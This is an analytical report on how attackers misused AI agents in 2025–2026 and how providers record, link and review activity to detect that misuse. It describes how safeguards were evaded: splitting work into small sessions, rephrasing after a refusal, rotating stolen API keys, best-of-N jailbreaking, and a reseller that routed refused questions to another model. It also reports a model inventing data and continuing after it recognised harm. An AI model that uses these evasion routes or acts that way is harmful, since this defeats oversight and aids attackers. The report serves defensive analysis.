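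Anthropic noticed the attack because it went on for so long. At its peak, it involved thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second, which no human operator could match. This partly supports OpenAI's argument that long tasks favour the defender, although Anthropic noticed only after the group had launched its campaign. A group that worked more slowly or used more accounts would have been harder to spot.

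Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began working on ways to detect attacks earlier and to investigate large distributed operations.

### The dispute over autonomy

The best-known number in the report is Anthropic's estimate, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The result depends heavily on what one counts. In one of the report's examples, Claude works for one to four hours, then a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Measured by time, the human share of that example is about 4%.

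But neither figure includes the work of building the software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people did it. He estimated that the operation would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, but said it was not fully automatic. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, including passwords that didn't work.

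Outside researchers had little to check these claims against. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered their doubts about the 90% figure. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations look for the same attacker. He also said existing tools could already do what the report described. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made the same complaint and rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks the AI had sped up or how often people had to step in.

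Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. For those recipients, this answers the complaint that defenders got nothing to work with. But the indicators can't be used to check the 80–90% figure, which would require the request logs or at least a detailed breakdown of them.

### Earlier cases, with and without an agent

Three months before, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a criminal who used a coding agent to steal data and extort the victims. The attacks hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. Anthropic shut down the accounts. According to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025), Anthropic also built a classifier for this kind of activity and added a new detection method, which suggests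 that its existing checks had not covered the pattern well. The espionage campaign came to light weeks later, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the new measures helped uncover it.

Anthropic's account of how independently the model acted also changed between the two cases. OODAloop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Klein saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" in the extortion case. In November, when explaining what was new about the espionage case, Anthropic said humans had still been very much in the loop in the extortion operation. Both descriptions may be defensible, but words like "autonomous" are too vague for comparing incidents.

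In a simpler case, from chat, a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Police said he had used ChatGPT to ask about explosives, among other things. OpenAI responded that the model had given him information already public on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity. Any classifier could have read the whole exchange, but it would not have known his purpose. Police discovered the misuse only when they investigated the explosion.

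In the other case, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write CVs and cover letters for invented job applicants, in a pattern that resembled North Korean schemes to place remote IT workers in foreign companies. Anthropic's August report covers a similar scheme. A software developer's CV is harmless in itself, and it becomes fraud only because the applicant doesn't exist. This problem existed before agents, but agents make it much larger.

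### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is more useful than the earlier reports because it often describes how the operations got past safeguards. The table shows five of these operations. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to each one.

| User's aim | Requests to Claude | Why the work got through | Known result |
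|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware for use on people in Iran | Web development and other programming | Small pieces, often in separate sessions | Tools for spying and stealing passwords, with no live attacks run through Claude |
| Guided weapons, by a group in Yemen | Guidance and control software | Purpose concealed and work divided among sessions | A rocket test that apparently failed |
| Goods for Russian state and defence customers, despite European trade controls | Price enquiries, tender documents, supplier searches | Each request was mundane | Enquiries to suppliers in several countries |
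| Dating apps with bots posing as people | Conversation in character | The prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion app | At least 25,000 people talked to the bots in two weeks |
| Surveillance for Iranian security bodies | Code for data-gathering tools | Claude refused openly stated profiling, but not much of the programming | Mass collection of social media users' identities |

The spyware case is the closest to the experiments on splitting. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests, but the safeguards "performed less consistently" once the user had broken the work into smaller sessions. The effect is in the same direction as in DecompBench, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests, so its size in real use remains unknown.

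The weapons group ran several instances of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The safeguards blocked many requests, but not all. Within hours of the rocket test, the group returned to ask Claude why the test had failed.

In the procurement case, Anthropic stresses how ordinary the requests were, and a company that asks for a quote on industrial parts does look like any other customer. But the same user also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. From Anthropic's description, the user doesn't seem to have been hiding this purpose from Claude, only mentioning it separately from the requests. A monitor that read the account's history could have connected the two.

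The dating apps are a harder case for conversation-level safeguards. They ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which sent or received roughly 2.4 million messages in two weeks, alongside a smaller number of real people who could appear on video when a customer got suspicious. According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor how the apps made money was visible in any exchange. This seems slightly overstated, since the instructions told the personas never to reveal that they were automated. But many legitimate role-play products presumably tell a model to stay in character too, and the evidence of fraud was in the apps and their advertising, which promised human company. In a few sampled conversations, the model recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. So even a monitor with the full trace would have needed to know something about the business.

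Another group, Chinese-speaking hackers who targeted about fifty organisations, routinely had a lead agent divide scouting and intrusion work among many subagents. The group also saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so each new session could continue the campaign. Unlike a user who clears the context after every request, this group left a record of its purpose in the files the agents loaded.

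Other failures had nothing to do with splitting or agents. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude correctly refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, then complied when the user rephrased the request. In a linked case, it complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Some operations in such a misuse report are therefore plain failures to refuse, and shouldn't be counted as evidence of a gap between chat and agents.

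### Blocked requests and where they went

The report's biology cases give a rare look at what happens after a classifier works. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and doesn't claim they meant harm. It was worried because their research could be used for weapons as well as medicine, and because some of them had links to military or state programmes.

In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter a virus. Anthropic found that the classifier had also blocked all the related exchanges. Investigators then found a platform that resold Claude access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform hid its content behind a zero data retention arrangement. Its developer had also added a fallback that used a competitor's model for questions Claude would refuse.

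Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer then made the routing stricter, adding a test that failed if a sensitive question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code. The developer had presented the job as a fix for a model that refused too many harmless questions, which is a common and reasonable complaint. The classifier worked as Anthropic designed it to, and the overall effect was to move the sensitive questions to a provider with looser rules.

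In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning risky experiments on bird flu and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The stronger models' classifiers blocked this subject, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models available. Anthropic judges that they gave mostly clerical help with data and study design. This is the best evidence in the report that conversation-level safeguards reduce harm in practice, because although they didn't stop the project, they limited it to models that weren't much use to it.

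Anthropic's biology classifier mostly didn't block three further cases. In one, a customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour, on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The proposed research aimed to weaken the virus, and the classifier didn't block it. Two other researchers worked on toxins and venoms with possible medical uses. Novel compounds fell outside the classifier's scope because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. One of these two researchers asked Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in progress reports.

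Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow the good uses and block the bad ones in such fields, because the text doesn't show which is which. It wants to restrict the most advanced biological help to users it has vetted. The cases support the conclusion about classifiers, but the argument for vetting is less convincing because resellers have been so good at posing as legitimate customers.

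### Stolen keys, resellers and open models

The monitors with a memory described in the previous section must be able to link requests from the same person. In several of the 2026 cases, attackers made this harder. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that identify a customer's software. The activist rotated between keys and blended the attacks into the rightful owners' traffic, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. A criminal group switched to a victim's key in the middle of an operation and used it for about three weeks.

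An attacker who steals a key benefits from the owner's good record, while a reseller's account combines requests from unrelated customers. The account behind the smallpox-related application served more than a dozen such customers. A detector that stores an account's most suspicious requests would have collected requests from several of them and judged them as one person's. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, each user ID belonged to one person or one attack, but real accounts can be shared in either of these ways.

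The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), warned in November about attacks that use ready-made software for running hacking agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September and largely blamed the combination of this software with cheap open models or illegally resold model access. Model providers can do little to stop misuse in either case.

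The NCSC is a useful check on the companies that sell the models because it hears from organisations that have been attacked. It found no new kinds of weakness behind the incidents and thought that ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. It also described the agents as easy to detect because they were noisy, but warned that future tools may be quieter. This matches the espionage campaign, which attracted attention through its volume of activity. Since noisy agents are easier to detect, the known cases probably over-represent careless or hurried attackers.

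### What the numbers leave out

Provider reports show that misuse happens and sometimes how the company noticed it, but they can't show how common it is. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are not typical, because it chose the most notable and novel ones.

Anthropic also analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them used AI for offensive tools such as malware. This figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so the share among all malicious users could be different.

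Suppose 1,000 accounts write malware and another 1,000 do harmful work that is harder to detect, such as sorting stolen data. If the safeguards catch 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, the company bans 600 malware accounts and 300 of the others. Malware accounts then make up two thirds of the bans, although they are only half of the accounts doing harm. A rise in bans from one year to the next could also mean either more misuse or better detection. The users who split their work most skilfully are the least likely to be among the banned accounts.

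A systematic search gives better evidence of misuse than a collection of bans, because it also covers traffic that was never flagged. Anthropic tried something like this for biology when it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, which gives at least a rough sense of how much of the activity was benign. But the search could cover only activity that Anthropic had already linked to those institutions, and resellers and zero data retention exist partly to prevent such links.

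Almost all the 2026 misuse in the report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found only one case on the stronger Fable and Mythos models, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. It credits those models' stricter safeguards for the absence of malicious hacking. Some evidence supports this. Employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. But attackers may have avoided Fable because of its price, or used it without Anthropic noticing.

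Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. A tip from investigators of the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to one in Kenya. Microsoft published its own report on a method that Russian spies had used to infect the devices of hotel guests. Their confirmation covers who the attackers were and what they did to their victims. No outsider has the records that would show what each safeguard detected, so Anthropic's own account is the only evidence of that. Its reports of failures are more credible than its reports of successes, since it had little to gain by reporting that a classifier let something through.

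### Whether the attackers needed the model

Nobody can calculate misuse uplift for these cases, because there is no comparison group. Anthropic reasonably judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, but it has to guess what the same people would have achieved without Claude.

How much an operation depended on the model is easier to guess in some cases than in others. One operation used Claude to recruit informants in Syria in the local Arabic dialect. The person running it spoke no Arabic, so those conversations required either a model or a translator. A consultant in Mali used Claude as the main engineering workforce for a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards, a job that would normally need a whole team. The espionage group's dependence on the model is harder to guess, because a state could hire ten hackers to do the work instead.

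Even where a model clearly mattered, it didn't have to be Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would have been better off with a private model, and suspected that the hackers wanted the world to notice them. No direct evidence supports that motive, and it seems at least as likely that they used Claude Code because it was the best tool available to them in the summer of 2025. By 2026 substitutes were clearly in use. The biology platform sent its refused questions to other models, and the NCSC's attackers could work with open models.

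Banning an account also doesn't disable what the agent has already made. The weapons group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude. The Malian system runs on its owner's computers with a local model, and Anthropic concedes that closing the consultant's account had no effect on it.

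## What providers need to record, link and review

To catch misuse by agents, a provider needs a record of the whole task, a way to tell which requests belong together, and someone who can act on what a monitor finds. Large providers can already do much of this on their own servers. The sharpest disagreement in 2026 was about storage, because those providers had promised many business customers that they would store nothing.

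### Recording tool results, code and files

A monitor that receives the cake agent's messages and tool calls, but not the results, has only a few web addresses, a script that multiplies by five and the word "Done". To find the recipe, it also needs the pages the agent opened, the script's output and the saved file.

Where each tool runs largely determines whether the provider has these records. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a guide for developers, lists what the company stores for each feature.

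| Part of the agent's work | Where it runs | What Anthropic stores |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution, including scripts that call tools | Anthropic's containers | Container data, for up to 30 days |
| Files kept in Anthropic's file service | Anthropic's servers | The files, until they expire or the customer deletes them |
| Agents that Anthropic hosts | Anthropic's servers | The session record, until the customer deletes it |
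| Command line, text editor and browser tools | The customer's systems | Nothing beyond its ordinary handling of requests |
| Mouse and keyboard control | The customer's systems | Nothing beyond its ordinary handling of requests |

The containers partly close one gap in coverage, because results that pass through a script without entering the model's context stay on Anthropic's machines for a while, and a monitor could read them there. The guide is about privacy and doesn't describe any safety checks on the containers' contents.

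The provider can record much less when a script runs on the customer's own computer. It has the script, because the model wrote it, and whatever output the customer's software sends back with the next request. A user who is misusing the agent controls that software and can send back the word "finished" instead of the recipe. Honest customers have no reason to do this, so the provider's records will be less complete for misuse than for ordinary use.

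Providers can also record the reasoning a model writes out. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning.

### Stopping a step before it runs

A provider also needs a check that can block irreversible steps, such as payments, before they happen. If the tool runs on the customer's machine, the last chance to block a step is after the model has written the tool call and before the server sends it to the customer's software. The provider then receives nothing until that software makes its next request.

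Classifiers and probes that score text as the model writes it can work at this point, but the evidence they need often doesn't exist yet. The toolset in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives Claude 17 actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking and typing, and the customer's application carries them all out. Claude often requests several in one turn. If it requests typing in a web form and then a click on "Send" in the same turn, the server gets no screenshot of the completed form before the click. A check that depends on the completed form would have to hold back the click and request a screenshot first. Doing this for every click would make the agent very slow, so a provider would probably do so only for a short list of risky actions.

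OpenAI already monitors GPT-6 Astra's tool use for agents that misbehave on their own, but this monitoring may not catch an agent that obeys a malicious user.

### Linking subagents and accounts

A subagent's request can reach the provider's server as a separate conversation. Without a link to the parent task, a question about cream from the subagent working on the filling looks like it came from an unrelated user. Anthropic's agent software records which call started each subagent, and a server-side monitor needs the same information. If it is missing, the provider could search for identical passages, since the parent's brief appears both in the parent's tool call and at the start of the subagent's conversation. This would connect the two as long as the provider has kept both copies.

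To link a user's separate tasks, a provider needs a stable identity for that user. Besides the optional user IDs, Anthropic offers developers user profiles, which hold information about their end customers but no prompts or answers. These profiles help when an honest developer's customers misbehave, but they do little against a reseller that wants its customers to look like one person or someone using a stolen API key.

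To detect a stolen key, the provider needs a record of how its owner normally uses it. If a key has been used for a year to write marketing copy and is suddenly used to scan networks at night, that record makes the change obvious. The provider can't make this comparison if its monitor discards each request after checking it.

### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic faced the problem of linking requests when it launched computer use in October 2024, which let Claude operate a desktop. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The individual requests look the same. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how the company tried to tell such users apart:

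1. Claude reads one interaction, which is the full prompt and the answer, and can include hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. It writes a summary of a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent, any effects in the real world and details such as the language used.
2. The system collects up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, and a model turns them into a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
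3. The model assigns the report to a level of harm, using definitions and examples in its instructions. The instructions also tell it to flag anything plainly harmful that the definitions don't cover.
4. A member of Anthropic's safeguards team reads the reports that this step singles out. If a report seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

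Summarising each interaction makes it possible to look across sessions. If 400 interactions have 200,000 tokens each, they total 80 million tokens, far too many for a model to read at once. Summaries of 300 tokens each would total 120,000, which fits in a context window. Because an agent resends its history at every step, a prompt from late in a task usually contains the earlier tool results too, which gives the summariser much more information than the transcript would.

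Anthropic's staff compared a sample of summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions hadn't mentioned them. Apart from activity by known red-teamers, the worst behaviour it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

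The 96% and 98% figures measure the quality of the summaries, not how much misuse the system caught. Sumers and colleagues also compared the harm levels with the reviewers' verdicts, but published no figures for that comparison. Missed cases would be hard to count this way anyway, because the reviewers started from the summaries and had no reason to open the originals if a user's summaries looked harmless.

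The first step has a more basic weakness, which is that it summarises each interaction separately. It might summarise one of the cake sessions as "the user converted some recipe quantities from ounces to grams". That is accurate and reasonably complete, but it leaves out the quantities, so no later step can reconstruct the recipe from summaries like this. At best, the report might mention several sessions about one bakery's cake, and a reviewer could go back to the originals if Anthropic still has them.

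### The thirty-day rule

Under its older form of zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers but no earlier text to compare with a new request. With those results, it could still combine weak signs of suspicious activity across requests. But if each part of a project is harmless by itself, a monitor has to compare the texts.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it withdrew zero data retention for that class of model. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required the company or the customer's cloud provider to keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days. One of Anthropic's reasons is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. A classifier that reads each prompt separately has hundreds of chances to make a mistake, whereas the attack is hard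 to miss when the prompts are read together. Anthropic also gives espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that shows up only across many requests. Attackers used its coding agent for both in 2025.

The rule came with restrictions on Anthropic's staff. By default, no staff member can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open some conversations, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. The system deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged that data or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

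A 30-day retention window would just about cover the activist who attacked political parties with stolen keys for a month, but someone who spreads 100 requests evenly over 90 days would never have more than about 33 of them in the window. In the example with faint traces, the AUC would fall from 0.92 to 0.79 if the scores expired along with the text.

The rule also applied only to Anthropic's strongest models. Nearly all the misuse in the company's September 2026 report involved weaker ones, for which business customers could keep zero data retention. Anthropic also lets a customer turn on storage for one workspace and leave it off in others. A user with access to both kinds of workspace could do the revealing part of a job on a weaker model in the unrecorded one.

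### What customers objected to

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes talks with more than 100 companies, the customers who complained about the rule generally understood why storage helps security. But a company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify all its own customers, rewrite contracts, and meet internal rules for storing and auditing the data. This can take a bank or a law firm months.

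Human review was another obstacle. Law and professional rules tightly restrict who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or reports on drug safety, and even a small team of reviewers at Anthropic isn't allowed to see them. Customers told Anthropic that if a person had to look at a flagged conversation, it should be one of their own employees.

OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, also raised the issue in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August. It previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI staff see the content, and said that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explicitly compared the two companies. Two weeks later, Anthropic was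 "backing away" from its requirement, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026).

"Backing away" fairly describes the change in who holds the data, since Anthropic gave up its own copy. But The Stack pointed out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

### Storage in the customer's cloud

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced on 1 September alongside Fable 5.1, moves the record into a cloud account that the customer controls. The customer can encrypt the record with its own keys and decide who has access. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer. Customers can choose separately whether to store the record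 themselves, manage the keys and rule out review by Anthropic's staff.

The public beta opened on 23 November. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, when the system detects a threat, it creates a Safety Case that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect the case from its own storage or load it into the software it uses for other security alerts. The team then reviews the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

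The table compares the arrangements for business customers. The third row assumes that the customer has chosen all the privacy options.

| Arrangement | Where the text is stored | Who can read flagged text | What the provider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's older zero data retention | Nowhere, unless Anthropic's systems flag it | Anthropic, if it has kept the text | Classifier results |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule, on its own platform | Anthropic's servers | A few approved reviewers at Anthropic | The text of flagged conversations |
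| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud | The customer's staff | The customer's report |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's under the customer's keys | The customer's staff | The type and severity of the alert |

Anthropic's two statements about keeping flagged text are hard to reconcile, and a bank's lawyers would want to know which one applies. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies keep copies of the data once it reaches the customer's storage, and that their staff cannot review it. But Anthropic warns that it may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention.

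The transition also created a gap, because Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. In the same announcement, it argued that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data "is not sufficient". For almost twelve weeks, some customers could therefore use its strongest public models under an arrangement that Anthropic considered inadequate. These customers were presumably large, known companies, which lowers the risk, but their credentials could still be stolen.

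Customers also lose some features. According to Anthropic, its hosted agents don't run under the new arrangement, although that service would give a monitor one of the most complete records. Code execution still works, but its data fall outside the arrangement and can stay with Anthropic for up to 30 days. The newest versions of the web search and web fetch tools use code execution by default, so a developer at a bank who doesn't know this could leave a lot of sensitive data with Anthropic while believing it was all in the bank's cloud.

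### Is it still zero retention?

The main objection is that the name is misleading. In its blog post *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention*, the software company MindStudio argues that Anthropic still reads the data. Anthropic's automated systems do read it, and the text now exists for longer than under the older arrangement, when nobody kept it.

The provider's computers have always had to process prompts for the model to answer them, and classifiers checked each request under the older arrangement too. The new risk comes from storing many sensitive conversations in one place, where a hacker might steal them or a court might order their disclosure. Keeping them in the customer's cloud doesn't remove that risk, but the customer already guards similar material. Employees may be worse off, because their employer's security team can now open conversations that previously weren't kept.

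The privacy promise limits safety research. Anthropic has said it won't use this data to train models or classifiers. If a customer's logs contain a new kind of attack, Anthropic can learn about it only from what the customer reports.

### Who should review the alerts

Legal reasons aside, customers have a good argument for doing the review themselves. They know what their employees are supposed to be doing. A bank's security team can quickly find out whether an engineer had permission to test a server for weaknesses, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have only the engineer's word. Customers also want to catch the use of stolen keys and agents that exceed their authority, because they bear the harm.

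Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that they now have to staff the alert queue. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and for each transfer of data.

Storage is probably the smaller expense. At about four bytes per token, a company whose agents generate a billion new tokens a day would accumulate 120 gigabytes in 30 days, which costs a few dollars a month at typical cloud prices. Screenshots would add to that, and so would saving every request in full. Each request repeats the ones before it, so a task of 1,000 steps would take up about 500 times the necessary space. Even then, the monthly bill would be in the low thousands of dollars.

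Human review costs more. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each alert. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the company gets 100 false alarms a day, which take 25 hours to review, or about three full-time jobs. At 0.05%, it gets five, which take a little over an hour. Anthropic's announcement gives no false-positive rate, so customers can't yet estimate their review workload from published figures. A well-run bank probably has very little deliberate misuse, so nearly all its alerts would be false. Reviewers who find nothing for months tend to stop looking carefully.

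The arrangement works much less well if the customer is the one misusing the model. The Russian procurement business in Anthropic's September report wouldn't have reported itself, and neither would the reseller that hid its biology customers behind zero data retention. Alerting such a customer could be worse than sending no alert, because the customer can work out which prompts triggered it and change its methods. A Safety Case leaves out the prompts, but the customer already has them. Automated attackers have beaten classifiers knowing only whether the system blocked each input.

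Honest companies also have reasons not to report misuse. A manager who finds that an employee used the company's account for hacking may prefer to dismiss the employee and tell nobody. If the company reported it, it could face lawsuits or lose access to the model.

OpenAI's design deals with this better, at least in principle. OpenAI receives the type and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer, though its staff never see the text. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can appeal and choose to share evidence. OpenAI would therefore notice if one customer kept setting off serious alerts about cyberattacks. It would have to act on automated alerts, however, and a security firm doing legitimate testing could set off the same ones. In August OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers and planned to start the rollout in September.

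Anthropic has some protection against dishonest customers. Its ordinary classifiers still block requests, and it can restrict who is eligible. It could also require a reply to each serious case within a fixed time, and send simulated attacks through a willing customer's account to measure how many the security team reports. The endorsements Anthropic published with its announcement, including one from Wells Fargo, mostly praise the control customers have over their data. They are good evidence that customers will accept the arrangement, but not of how much misuse it will catch, because no customer had used the finished system yet.

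### Activity that no single provider can record

Anthropic wants to detect misuse "across time and accounts". If each customer's data are stored separately under separate encryption keys, accounts within one company are the easiest to compare. A user who divides a project between two employers, or between a stolen API key and a personal account, would be harder to detect. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the system would connect those accounts.

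Cloud platforms divide the record further. Companies can buy access to Claude from Amazon or Google, and Pogorelec reports that in some of these arrangements the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data never leave its environment. This is good for privacy, but someone who uses both Anthropic's own platform and Amazon's could leave part of the evidence with each company.

Providers have even less access to what happens on other companies' models. The biology platform, for example, sent its sensitive questions to a competitor's model. Providers can warn one another, as OpenAI did about the propaganda operation in Kenya. But the new privacy arrangements make this harder, because an investigator who can't read the conversations has little to pass on except an account name and the type of alert.

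When a user runs an open model on their own computer, no provider can record anything. The user could ask a guarded model for only the parts that the open model can't manage. Those may be few, since one large open model in the misuse-uplift tests gained nothing from GPT-5's help. An agent that breaks into a company's network still leaves traces in that company's logs, whichever model directed it.
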